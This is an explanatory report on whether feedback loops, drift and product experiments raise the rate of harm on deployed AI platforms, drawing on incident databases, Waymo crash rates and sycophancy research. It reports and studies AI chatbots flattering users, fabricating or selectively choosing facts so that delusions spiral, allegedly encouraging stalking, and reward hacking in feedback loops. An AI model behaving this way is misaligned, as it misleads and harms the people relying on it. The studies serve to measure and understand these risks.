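# How user feedback, drift and product experiments raise the risk of harm on deployed AI platforms

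## How does an AI platform change after release, and what counts as an incident?

An AI platform is an online service through which many people use an artificial intelligence model that a company runs on its own computers. The best-known example is ChatGPT, the chatbot that OpenAI launched in 2022. A platform keeps changing after its release because the company replaces the model, rewrites its instructions and adds functions, and users find new things to ask of it. Companies test a model before releasing it, but most of these tests take place in controlled settings that leave out the dynamics of real use, as Rao, Keller and colleagues pointed out in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (2026), a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. A model can also give different answers to the same question, so even a thorough test only samples its behaviour.

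### The parts of a platform

The core of an AI platform is a large language model, a program that produces text one fragment at a time and whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers fixed during training. Users always deal with more than the model itself. Before the user's first message, the company gives the model a system prompt, which contains written instructions on matters such as tone and limits. Settings determine, for instance, how long the model reasons before it answers. A memory feature carries facts about the user from one conversation to the next. Other software searches the web, screens messages for dangerous content or picks which of several models will reply. Users are also part of the system, because the model responds to what they type.

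A company can change any of these parts and leave the rest alone, and the dated entries in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* show how often this happens. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI shortened the time that GPT-5.2 Thinking spends on reasoning, because users seemed to prefer faster replies. It also accidentally reduced the reasoning time for the Extended setting and did not restore it until 4 February, so people who had chosen longer reasoning got less of it for 25 days. On 22 January it updated the system prompt of GPT-5.2 Instant to make the model more conversational. When it retired its GPT-5.1 models in March, conversations that users had begun with them continued automatically with newer ones. Some changes bear directly on safety, such as the one in October 2025 to which model takes over when a user shows signs of acute distress.

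The pace of change has not slowed. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes*, in October 2026 ChatGPT gained a slide editor, a new voice model and a new generation of model that can reply with interactive graphics. OpenAI was also still extending access to "dots", agents that keep working between conversations. It released many of these changes gradually, so two people who open ChatGPT on the same day may be using different versions of it.

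People change how they use a platform, and release notes don't record this. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI observed that people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much a year before. A rise in harm between two dates therefore has many possible causes, and a new model is only the most visible.

### From training to release

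In pre-training, a model learns to predict the next fragment of text across a vast body of writing, much of it from the web. The resulting model can continue a document but does not yet behave like an assistant. It learns to do so in post-training, which at OpenAI has two steps. The company first trains the model to imitate a broad set of ideal responses, written by people or by existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning. The model writes responses to a prompt, and the company rates them and adjusts the model to make highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

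The ratings combine several reward signals, which score whether an answer is correct, whether it is helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's published rules of behaviour, and whether users like it. The overall rating depends on both these scores and the weight given to each signal. As a simplified example, suppose a user shows the model a weak business plan. A candid reply scores 0.9 for accuracy and 0.4 for user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. With weights of 0.8 on accuracy and 0.2 on approval, the candid reply rates higher, by 0.80 to 0.66. With the same scores but equal weights, the flattering reply rates higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. Such flattery is a form of sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests.

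OpenAI made five major updates to its GPT-4o model in the year to May 2025, each with new post-training. Each update went through a series of checks before release, beginning with offline evaluations, in which the company runs the model on prepared sets of prompts without live users. These evaluations cover mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, and are meant to catch a loss of ability, such as when an update makes the model friendlier but worse at algebra. Experts on the staff also spend a lot of time talking with the model, in sessions OpenAI calls "vibe checks", to find faults that don't show up in the scores, such as a tone that feels wrong.

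Safety evaluations in 2025 were narrower, dealing mostly with direct harm by a malicious user, and also with the model's answers in high-stakes situations such as a conversation about suicide. A bad result could stop the release. OpenAI also measured hallucination (confidently stating falsehoods) and deception, but mainly to track progress, not to decide whether to block a launch. For its most advanced models, it added tests of whether the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, and red teaming, in which people deliberately try to make the model misbehave.

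OpenAI then gave the new model to a small share of users in an A/B test. In such a test, a company randomly gives some users one version of a product and others another, then compares the groups on chosen measures. For example, it might give one user in a hundred the new model and check whether they press thumbs-up more often than the rest. OpenAI looked at thumbs ratings, preferences between two answers shown side by side, and patterns of use. The test should catch a model that does well on prepared prompts but disappoints people in practice. However, it covers only what the company chose to measure, and a small test may include too few users for a rare harm to appear.

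Full rollout comes last, and moving from a small test to all users greatly increases the number of people an overlooked fault can reach. In April 2025 OpenAI rolled out a GPT-4o update over two days after it had gone through all these checks, then began to withdraw it three days later because it was too sycophantic. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Rollout is also a check, because some faults show only in live traffic. In June 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of a smaller model, o4-mini, within a week of deploying it, after automated monitoring detected a rise in flagged content.

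### Incidents, counts and rates

An incident is an event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, as when a user follows a chatbot's wrong advice about a medicine and ends up in hospital. No consensus definition had emerged by July 2025, according to *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), and two public collections differ on whether near harm counts. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts only events with actual harm as incidents and files those that could plausibly lead to harm as "hazards", according to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. The AI Incident Database includes near harm, and it records allegations without ruling on each of them.

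The archive's editors apply a but-for test from Atherton and McGregor's *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026), which asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the harm, as when a bank employee stops a customer from sending money to a fraudster who has cloned a voice. An event usually does not count if a robot detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down, or if a chatbot gives a wrong answer that nobody relies on.

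Under that last rule, a chatbot could give a million sycophantic answers without an incident, until somebody acts on one. How often a model behaves badly is separate from how often people are harmed, so more frequent bad behavior is at most a reason to expect more frequent harm.

The incident count is the number of incidents recorded in a period. The incident rate is that count divided by exposure, which is the amount of use in which a harm could occur, such as the number of conversations in the same period. If a platform has 100 incidents among 10 million users in one year and 200 among 40 million in the next, its count doubles but its rate halves, from 1 per 100,000 users to 1 per 200,000. The aviation industry measures safety this way. The AI Incident Database cites an 81-fold fall in aviation deaths per passenger mile since 1970.

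Chatbots have no obvious unit of use for calculating incident rates, as transport has the passenger mile. Incidents can be measured per user, per conversation or per message, and the choice can determine whether harm appears to be rising. If a harm arises mainly in long conversations with people in distress, the rate per message could stay flat while those conversations grew more dangerous, because the total also includes messages about things like recipes and spreadsheet formulas.

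### Feedback loops and drift

A feedback loop is a process in which a system's outputs change its later inputs or training data, which change its later outputs. *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a voice assistant that recognizes non-native speakers poorly, so they stop using it. New recordings then come from native speakers, and the next model may serve non-native speakers even worse. Retraining creates a loop only if the new data depend on what the system did before, as when a lender's model learns about repayment only from people who got a loan. Pagan and colleagues found that loops can reduce a bias as well as reinforce it, so finding a loop on a platform does not establish whether harm will rise or fall.

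Drift is a change over time in a system's inputs, in what the right output is, or in its behaviour, relative to what the company tested. If a chatbot passed its tests on homework and coding questions and later receives thousands of questions about divorce, its inputs have drifted. Loops are one cause of drift, because they change the statistical make-up of the data. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) traces this connection. Drift can also happen without a loop, as when a new tax law makes a previously correct answer wrong.

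On a chatbot platform, the fastest loop runs inside a single conversation. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) models it as repeated rounds of four steps: the user voices an opinion, the chatbot gathers relevant facts, the chatbot chooses what to report, and the user adjusts her belief, which shapes her next message. A sycophantic chatbot reports whatever best supports the opinion she has just voiced, true or not. This can happen in minutes, without any change to the model itself. Software agents can enter similar loops with their surroundings. *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (Pan, Jones and colleagues, 2024) describes models whose outputs change the world, which then affects their next outputs.

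A slower feedback loop runs across product updates, over weeks or months. Users rate answers, the company turns the ratings into a reward signal, the next version produces more of what users approved, and users then rate that version. User preferences can also change the product without any training, as when OpenAI shortened reasoning times because users preferred speed. Across updates, one person's approval affects the answers other people receive, which cannot happen within a single conversation.

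In the slowest feedback loop, which takes years, models write text that reaches the web and developers train later models on it. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) estimated that about 24% of crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026. The share had grown by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with 4.6 points a year in the two years before. It was lowest, at 11.6%, on the most widely linked sites. Errors could compound from one generation of models to the next this way, as *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance* (2025) warns, and also when the people who label training data hand the work to an AI.

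People's beliefs may go through the same loop, in which models absorb them, reinforce them and absorb them again. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports sudden, lasting drops in diversity after new GPT models came out. These drops are consistent with the loop, but anything else that changed with those releases could also explain them. So far, most evidence for the slow loop shows only that its individual steps occur, and hardly any of it concerns harm.

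### The causal claim and the evidence it needs

This report examines the claim that feedback loops, drift and product experiments cause more harm as a platform grows. The weak form of the claim is that the number of incidents rises. Growth itself accounts for much of that increase, since four times the use brings four times the incidents at a constant rate. The strong form is that the rate also rises. Each conversation becomes more dangerous on average because user approval pushes the model towards harmful answers, use moves away from what the company tested, or experiments favour versions that people like but that serve them badly.

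A rising count of incidents cannot establish the strong form of the claim. That requires at least a rate, measured the same way before and after a change. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes one such measurement. Before release, the company takes recent conversations, replaces the old model's reply with one from the new model, and counts how often the new model misbehaves. This rate serves as a forecast, which the company compares with the rate in live traffic after release. Across several GPT-5 models, the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5.

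The method cannot be expected to measure behaviours rarer than 1 in 200,000 messages. On a platform with a billion messages a day, a behaviour at that threshold would occur 5,000 times daily. The forecasts are also based on past traffic, and OpenAI expects any release to change what users type. In its system card (published safety documentation) for GPT-5.4 Thinking, OpenAI cautioned that traffic drift made such estimates imperfect. The method also counts only what a model wrote and does not measure the harm to the reader.

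To blame a particular loop for harm, someone also has to break the loop and see whether the harm falls. Chandra and colleagues did this in simulation by comparing the sycophantic chatbot with one that made random claims regardless of what the user believed. At every level of sycophancy above zero, simulated users became at least 99% certain of a falsehood more often with the sycophantic chatbot. The comparison isolates the loop's effect, but only on simulated users. On a live platform, the nearest equivalent is an A/B test that withholds one change from a random group of users and tracks what happens to people with and without it. A rollback, the return to an earlier version, gives weaker evidence because other parts of the platform and the news can change in the same week.

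Evidence against the strong form of the claim would include a rate of harm that stayed level through many updates, or a finding that breaking the feedback loop made no difference to harm. Research of this kind is scarce. After three workshops and a review of 87 papers, Rao and colleagues listed insufficient research on human-AI feedback loops as one gap in the monitoring of deployed systems.

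## Is harm becoming more frequent, or are there only more reports of it?

The number of recorded AI incidents is rising fast. The AI Incident Database lists 362 incidents for 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024, and its yearly total stayed under 100 until 2022. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, a yearly survey of the field, gives these figures and also those from the OECD's monitor, where the monthly number of incidents peaked at 435 in January 2026, with a six-month average of 326. Neither count adjusts for how much people use AI, so both could rise because use grew or because journalists wrote about AI's failures more often.

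### How the databases collect cases

People submit news reports to the AI Incident Database, and its editors check how far an AI system was involved and merge reports of the same event into one entry. Stanford HAI considers these records more reliable than automated ones, but notes that they appear slowly and are skewed towards English-language media and prominent cases.

The OECD's monitor relies on software, which is largely why it finds about ten times as many incidents a month. A news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. Around 1,000 of these groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards those that look irrelevant, and a larger model sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The software then classifies each article separately and gives the event the label most of its articles received.

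This method can count one event several times. The software adds new articles to an event for only four days, and the OECD warns that later articles are likely to enter as a separate event. A trial or long investigation could therefore produce several "incidents". The OECD adopted language models in November 2024 and then began relabelling its older entries. Until it finishes, a chart from 2020 to 2026 combines data produced by two methods.

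The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* also includes a very wide range of items. Its entries for 1 December 2026 include a former OpenAI researcher's warning of a collapse in asset prices and a plan by Nvidia and SpaceX to put a data centre in orbit, both filed as hazards. An AI-assisted attack on Canadian government networks seems to appear twice that day, once on its own and once together with a test in which OpenAI's models broke into a simulated company network.

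The monitor held about 19,533 incidents and hazards at the start of December, up from about 17,048 when the OECD showed its total in mid-September. The total grew by some 2,500 in eleven weeks, but it includes warnings of harm as well as harm, and relabelled older events may have added to it. The OECD also notes that incidents have fallen as a share of all AI news. Measuring incidents this way corrects for growing attention to AI but not for its growing use. If news about AI grew faster than AI use, the share could fall while each use became more dangerous.

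The AI Incident Database has grown through 2026 too. It added 101 entries from August to October 2025 and 108 from November to January, according to Daniel Atherton, one of its editors. Judging by the entry numbers, it added another 109 from February to April 2026. It added 148 from May to July, over a third more than in the previous three months. In August, Atherton (2026) warned in *AI Incident Roundup* against treating clusters in the May to July entries as measures of how often harm occurred, because they partly reflect what the editors had researched.

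Kosovo is his main example. Reports of manipulated media around an election there led him to search local coverage and work backwards. The batch contains 15 entries about the country, which has fewer than two million people, and 14 of them are among the batch's 25 entries on political influence operations. Without the Kosovo entries, the batch would still be larger than the one before, but it also includes older chatbot and robotaxi cases that the editors had only just processed. Fewer than half of the 148 events took place in the three months in question, and one, a wrongful arrest, dates from 2021.

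Even a complete list of incidents would be a poor measure of harm, because one incident can involve any number of victims. In the same batch, Discord's wrongful ban of more than 8,000 users counts as one incident, and so does one Canadian woman's loss of $14,000 in a cryptocurrency scam. The count can stay flat while the number of victims grows, or rise because editors recorded many small cases separately.

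### What a count is made of

The number of incidents that a database records for a chatbot is the product of four quantities:

**recorded incidents = users × conversations per user × chance of harm per conversation × chance that a harm is reported**

Suppose a chatbot has 500 million weekly users who each hold five conversations a week, and one conversation in ten million ends in harm. That makes 2.5 billion conversations and 250 harms a week. If 2% of those harms reach a database, it records five a week. The table shows four ways that number could rise to eight. Everything in the table except the numbers of users is invented.

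| What changes | Weekly users | Harms per 10 million conversations | Harms per week | Share reported | Recorded incidents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 500 million | 1 | 250 | 2% | 5 |
| Only use grows | 800 million | 1 | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| Only danger grows | 500 million | 1.6 | 400 | 2% | 8 |
| Only reporting grows | 500 million | 1 | 250 | 3.2% | 8 |
| Use and reporting grow, danger halves | 800 million | 0.5 | 200 | 4% | 8 |

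In the last row, recorded incidents rise by 60% while the number of harms falls by 20%. The final column is the same as in the case where every conversation has become 60% more dangerous.

The user numbers are for ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users in April 2025 and, according to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, 800 million that October, a rise of 60%. The four quantities multiply, so their growth factors do too. If recorded incidents grew by a factor of 1.55 and users by 1.60, the product of the other three quantities must have changed by a factor of 1.55 ÷ 1.60, or 0.97. If conversations per user and the likelihood of reporting stayed constant, the chance of harm per conversation would have fallen by 3%. If conversations per user stayed constant but reporting became 50% more likely, the chance of harm per conversation would have fallen by 35%.

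This calculation is only an illustration. The database covers face recognition, driverless cars, deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio) and other systems besides chatbots, so ChatGPT's users are the wrong denominator for most of its entries. The periods also differ, because the 55% rise is between two calendar years, while ChatGPT's weekly users grew by 60% in six months, which would be 156% in a full year at the same pace. The number of weekly users also doesn't measure how long people talk to a chatbot or what they discuss. The calculation does show that the growth in use seen in 2025 is enough to produce a 55% rise without any increase in danger.

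It is hard to establish how much reporting has changed. In *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms*, Atherton told Booth (2026) that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny of AI, and that all the world's reporting captures only a fraction of the harm people experience. Both can be true. If the number of harms stayed the same and journalists covered 1% of them one year and 2% the next, the count would double and 98% would still be missing. Legal reporting duties don't yet make up for this, because the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI cover only the most serious incidents.

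A survey of business leaders by the AI Index and the consulting firm McKinsey offers evidence that does not depend on journalists. It covered many countries, though not China, and asked whether the leaders' organisations had experienced AI incidents. In both 2024 and 2025, 8% said they had, according to Stanford HAI. Within that group, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%. Affected organisations therefore tended to have more incidents in 2025, even though the share of organisations affected did not grow. Heavier use of AI within the same companies or better record-keeping could explain the increase, and the group is a small part of the sample.

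### What a true rate needs

Crash data for driverless cars come much closer to a true rate. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, requires operators to report crashes, including ones with only minor damage. Injuries and airbag deployments are fairly clear events, and the distance driven is a natural measure of exposure. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company, publishes its crash rates and the miles it has driven. It also warns that its incident count can rise while the rate falls.

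Between two of Waymo's own updates, the total number of crashes with an injury rose by about 16%, while the rate per mile fell by 6%. Waymo recorded 0.71 such crashes per million miles over 220.6 million miles without a human driver up to March 2026, and 0.67 over 271.3 million miles up to June. Multiplying rates by miles gives about 157 injury crashes by March and 182 by June.

The test is weaker than it looks because these are running totals, so the count could not have gone down. A better test is the driving between the two updates, when Waymo's cars covered 50.7 million miles and had about 25 injury crashes, roughly 0.5 per million miles. At the earlier rate they would have had 36. Chance could explain that gap, but the injury rate fell in all five cities where Waymo reports it, so the overall fall was not just a result of more driving in the safer cities. The rate of crashes that set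 off an airbag changed less, from 0.30 to 0.29 per million miles, and it rose slightly in San Francisco, Los Angeles and Atlanta. Harm per mile therefore seems to have held steady or fallen while the fleet's mileage grew by almost a quarter.

The comparison with human drivers needs more adjustment. Waymo gives a human rate of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles, which makes its own rate 82% lower. The human figure comes from police records, which Waymo adjusts upwards because the regulator estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without that correction, the human rate would be about 2.6, and Waymo's would still be 74% lower. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most, since some streets are more dangerous than others. A chatbot company would similarly have to adjust for conversation topics to compare two years fairly. Otherwise,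 a shift in users' questions from spreadsheets to divorce could look like a change in the model.

Independent researchers have found a similar but smaller difference. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US research body funded by insurers, found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, over roughly 50 million miles. That is 68% fewer, as TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reported. Austin was an exception, according to Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026), although Waymo's own figures for the city show 84% fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Because the result varies this much with the study's data and method, it should be interpreted cautiously. Hughes (2026), in *IIHS Claims Waymos Are Safer Than Human Drivers*, objected that crash data on driverless cars are much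 harder to sort through than data on human drivers.

Other critics question how far the results extend. The institute itself considers the data promising but narrow (Washington, 2026, *IIHS Says Waymo Data Point to Lower Crash Rates in Limited Deployments*). A trade association of insurers wants claims data on severity, causes and repair costs before its members price driverless miles differently. Analysts cited by Quartz (2026) point out that the cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped. Waymo also reports 95% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers would have had, but that figure is based on only about three crashes, where the human rate would predict 58. None of these objections suggests that the rate has risen as the service grew. The experts Perez (2026) consulted in October for *What experts say about LA's autonomous cars and their safety record* thought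 the record was improving, with caveats.

Crash rates leave out some of what people would call harm. Waymo's comparison excludes collisions in which nothing touched its car, and it does not count cases where a robotaxi blocks an ambulance. The AI Incident Database includes such events. From May to July 2026, its editors added at least six entries about Waymo cars, including one that reportedly obstructed an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting and another that was swept away by floodwater. Only one of those six events happened during those three months. Anyone tracking Waymo's safety through new database entries would have seen a cluster of incidents while the injury rate was steady or falling.

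So a service can grow quickly and keep changing its software without becoming more dangerous per use. This may not be true of chatbots, because users may well prefer a flattering answer to a sound one, whereas taxi passengers have little reason to reward dangerous driving.

### Which harms are rising

The counts also mix harms with very different causes. Atherton sorts the 148 entries from May to July 2026 into ten groups. Scams and impersonation account for 27, political influence operations for 25, and sexual deepfakes and related abuse for 12. These 64 cases make up 43% of the total, and in most of them someone deliberately used AI to deceive or hurt another person. Voice-cloning fraud, for example, does not depend on a chatbot having learned to flatter users or on a model's inputs having drifted. Such crimes can become more common simply because the tools get better and cheaper.

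The longer record shows the same trend. Reports of malicious use have grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other type, according to Booth. Since 2023, incidents involving deepfake video have outnumbered those involving driverless cars, face recognition and content moderation combined. In the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker*, which classifies the database's entries, the share of incidents caused deliberately has risen every year since 2021, while the share caused by a system's lack of capability or robustness has fallen every year. Systems that generate images, video or voices now account for around half of all reported incidents.

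These trends do not mean that AI systems fail less often, because a share can fall while the number of incidents rises. The labels are also uncertain, because a language model assigns them. Booth reports that incidents of AI-generated misinformation fell in 2025, but according to the tracker's summary, false or misleading information has grown as a proportion every year since 2022. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study that compared eight language models with expert reviewers to test how far such labels can be trusted. An OECD working paper, *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, avoids some of this difficulty by making a more modest claim. It sorts news reports into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of coverage, which rises for some themes, falls for others and fluctuates for the rest.

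A single incident can also involve both misuse and a product change. In late December 2025 an update to Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, let users sexualize photographs of real women and children on a large scale. Booth cites an estimate that Grok was soon producing 6,700 such images an hour. The users acted deliberately, but the update made it easy, so a database that classifies the images as misuse will miss part of the cause. An earlier update had also caused trouble. Stanford HAI recounts that Grok praised Hitler in July 2025, shortly after xAI relaxed its safety filters.

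### How much of the rise could feedback loops and drift explain?

The cases most likely to involve feedback loops on a chatbot platform are in Atherton's group for chatbots and interpersonal, self-harm or violence risks. It has 11 entries, 7% of the batch, and at least eight date from 2024 or 2025. In four, the user already intended violence and allegedly asked ChatGPT about it, as with a planned school stabbing in Finland. Three describe something closer to a loop: a man in Maine whose delusional state before a killing reportedly involved ChatGPT, a Pittsburgh man whose stalking it allegedly encouraged, and a Californian whose delusions GPT-4o allegedly reinforced before he attempted suicide. Even if these allegations are true, a news report can rarely establish whether the chatbot caused the belief, strengthened it or merely went along with it.

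Other system failures have less to do with these mechanisms. The batch has 19 entries about errors in court filings, journalism and official documents, many of them citations that a chatbot invented. Lawyers have been submitting such citations since 2023, and their number would grow even without a feedback loop if more people used chatbots that still invent them. Drift could play a part if people now use chatbots for legal work that the companies never tested, but the entries don't include enough information to check this.

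These numbers give a rough ceiling. If chatbot harms also made up 7% of the 362 incidents in 2025, and there had been none in 2024, they would account for about 27 of the 129 additional incidents, or a fifth of the rise. Counting only the cases that resemble a loop, at 2% of the total, lowers the figure to about seven incidents, or one in twenty. Both calculations apply the make-up of a 2026 batch to an earlier year, which is the kind of inference Atherton advises against, so they indicate only an order of magnitude. They also leave out the Grok cases, where a product change plainly contributed.

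Feedback loops and drift can therefore explain only a small part of the rise in recorded incidents. Most of it seems to come from deliberate misuse, wider use of AI and closer attention from journalists and editors. But incident databases are a poor measure of how much harm the loops do. A deepfake of a prime minister is public from the start, whereas a person whose chatbot gradually talks them into a bad decision may never realize it, let alone tell a reporter. Booth's article records a rise in incidents arising from people's interactions with AI, including delusions that chatbots allegedly encouraged, but more users and more coverage would also produce that rise. To tell these explanations apart, researchers need figures from inside the platforms, such as the growing share of flagged conversations on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chatbot site, or OpenAI's estimates of how many users show signs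 of a mental health crisis.

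## How can a chatbot and its user push each other further in one direction?

A user who talks with a chatbot that tends to agree can move from a vague suspicion to a firm belief without learning anything reliable about the world. Researchers call the extreme cases delusional spirals. Mathematical models show how a spiral could arise, and experiments with volunteers have confirmed some of the steps.

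### A model of a spiral

In the four-step model by Chandra and colleagues, a user might wonder whether a vaccine is safe. It is safe in the simulated world, but she starts out undecided, at 50%. In each round, she voices an opinion chosen at random according to her belief, so if she is 60% sure that the vaccine is dangerous, she says so 60% of the time. The chatbot then looks at two pieces of evidence, such as a new study and a report of one child's reaction to the injection. Each piece has a 3/5 chance of pointing towards the truth and otherwise points towards the falsehood.

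The chatbot mentions only one of the two. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it correctly, while a sycophantic one backs her opinion, with an invented fact if necessary. She takes every reply to be impartial and updates her belief by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a belief by how much likelier the evidence is if the belief is true than if it is false. Evidence of danger has a probability of 3/5 if the vaccine is dangerous and 2/5 if it is safe. Each such reply therefore multiplies her odds by 3/5 ÷ 2/5, or 1.5, and a reply that points to safety divides them by 1.5. Once she has received *n* more replies for danger than for safety:

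**odds of the false belief = 1.5ⁿ**

She starts at odds of 1 to 1, and 99% certainty means odds of 99 to 1. Eleven net validations bring her to 86 to 1, and twelve bring her to 130 to 1, or 99.2%.

An impartial chatbot's misleading replies will rarely outnumber its other replies by twelve, because only 40% of its replies are misleading, whatever the user believes. The chance that they ever do is (2/3)¹², or less than 0.8%. With a sycophantic chatbot, the chance of another misleading reply grows as the user's false belief grows. The table shows this increase, calculated from the model's rules.

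| Net replies towards the falsehood | Her belief in it | Next reply misleads: impartial chatbot | Sycophantic half the time | Always sycophantic | Always sycophantic, but truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 40% | 45% | 50% | 40% |
| 1 | 60% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| 2 | 69% | 40% | 55% | 69% | 49% |
| 3 | 77% | 40% | 59% | 77% | 53% |
| 5 | 88% | 40% | 64% | 88% | 58% |
| 12 | 99% | 40% | 70% | 99% | 64% |

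When the figure exceeds 50%, the next reply is more likely to move her further from the truth than back toward it. If the chatbot is sycophantic half the time, the figure passes 50% once she has had two more replies in the wrong direction than in the right one, which can easily happen by chance. As a rough guide to real products, Chandra and colleagues cite a 2025 measurement of 50% to 70% sycophancy in leading models.

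They ran 10,000 simulated conversations of 100 rounds at each of eleven levels of sycophancy, and counted how many users ever became 99% sure of the falsehood. Almost none did with the impartial chatbot, but half did with the fully sycophantic one. A fully sycophantic chatbot passes on no information about the vaccine, so users are equally likely to end up believing the truth or the falsehood, depending largely on early luck. Under the model's rules, a user who is one reply ahead in either direction will end up on that side about 74% of the time, and a user who is three ahead will do so 97% of the time. The chatbot only agrees with each message and isn't designed to persuade the user of anything, and a user who drifts towards the truth becomes just as overconfident.

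### Why truthful replies and warnings only partly help

A sycophantic chatbot that never makes things up can still mislead its user by choosing which facts to mention. In the model, it has two facts to choose from. When the user says that the vaccine is dangerous, the chatbot can support her unless both facts point to safety, which happens 36% of the time (3/5 × 3/5). It therefore misleads her in 64% of such rounds, compared with 100% for a chatbot that fabricates. As the last column of the table shows, the user has to be three replies off course, rather than one, before the conversation tends to carry her further away. Chandra and colleagues found fewer spirals with the truthful sycophant than with the fabricating one at every level of sycophancy, but still significantly more than with an impartial chatbot, even when only one reply in ten was sycophantic.

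They also simulated a user who knows that chatbots can be sycophantic and tries to work out how sycophantic hers is. If it nearly always agrees with her, she soon notices that the evidence it gives depends on her opinions, stops trusting it and stays undecided. A chatbot that flatters her less often is harder to detect, because many of its replies are informative. Spirals were therefore more common than with an impartial chatbot when between 10% and 50% of replies were sycophantic, and became rarer from 60% upwards.

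With both remedies together, spirals were again rarer than for users without a warning, but they remained above the baseline once a fifth of replies were sycophantic. A sycophantic chatbot that stated only true facts misled warned users more than one that fabricated, probably because a biased choice among true facts is harder to detect. Users outside the simulation also seem to spiral despite suspecting flattery. According to press reports that Chandra and colleagues cite, Eugene Torres, an accountant who came to believe he was trapped in a false universe, and Allan Brooks, who believed he had made a mathematical discovery, both continued to spiral after they began to suspect their chatbots of flattery.

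### What the ideal reasoner leaves out

Chandra and colleagues regard their simulated user as an upper limit on how well people could resist a chatbot's influence, since real people reason less carefully. But that limit applies only to people with the same information. The simulated user can't consult a doctor, friend or newspaper, or end the conversation. It also counts each reply as new evidence, whereas a real person may give little weight to yet another article that makes the same point.

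The user's initial belief also matters. Someone who gives a strange idea a 1% chance would need 23 net validations to reach 99%, and at first she would voice the idea only once in a hundred messages. The model therefore suits questions on which people are undecided better than the belief that one's chatbot has come to life. It omits mania, loneliness and lack of sleep, any of which might make an outlandish idea seem plausible. As Chandra and colleagues acknowledge, it also omits the hours people spend with a chatbot and their withdrawal from friends.

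### Experiments on people

Batista and Griffiths (2026) used a number puzzle to test directly whether real people respond as such models predict. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, they showed 557 people the sequence 2-4-6 and asked them to guess the rule behind it. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but many people guess something narrower, such as "goes up by two". Seeing 8-10-12 next would make that guess look right, while 2-8-14 would reveal the mistake. Participants saw three sequences and stated a guess and their confidence after each. GPT-5.1 generated the second and third sequences, following instructions that differed between five randomly assigned groups.

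When GPT-5.1 had no special instructions on which sequences to choose, only 5.9% of people found the rule, but average confidence rose by 5.4 points out of 100. Results were similar when the researchers told the model to confirm each guess, with 8.4% finding the rule and confidence rising by 9.5 points. In the group that saw random even numbers, 29.5% found the rule and confidence fell by 57 points, so many of those who failed knew that they had not solved it.

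Batista and Griffiths had predicted this pattern with a Bayesian model in which the chatbot never lies but takes its examples from whatever the user currently believes. On average, users in that model get no closer to the truth, but each grows more confident in an early guess. The experiment fits the prediction, with three caveats. Telling the chatbot to contradict people's guesses raised discovery only to 14.1%, and the difference from the confirming group could be due to chance. More people in the random group left before giving a final confidence rating. The experiment also used a five-minute puzzle, so it didn't test beliefs that people care about.

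*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) examined sycophancy in chatbots' responses to personal conflicts. The researchers gave 11 models posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. The models sided with the writer in 51% of the cases in which the forum had found the writer at fault. The researchers also ran two experiments, in which they randomly assigned participants to a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic AI. In one, 804 people read about a conflict, imagined that they were the person in the wrong, and read an AI's reply, which was either sycophantic or more critical. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds.

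After the live chat, people who had used the sycophantic chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale, and were half a point less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. The differences were larger for the imagined conflicts, at 2.0 and 1.5 points. Controlling for personality, demographics and attitudes to AI barely changed these results. The sycophantic chatbot also mentioned the other person less often, which may be one reason people felt less need to make amends.

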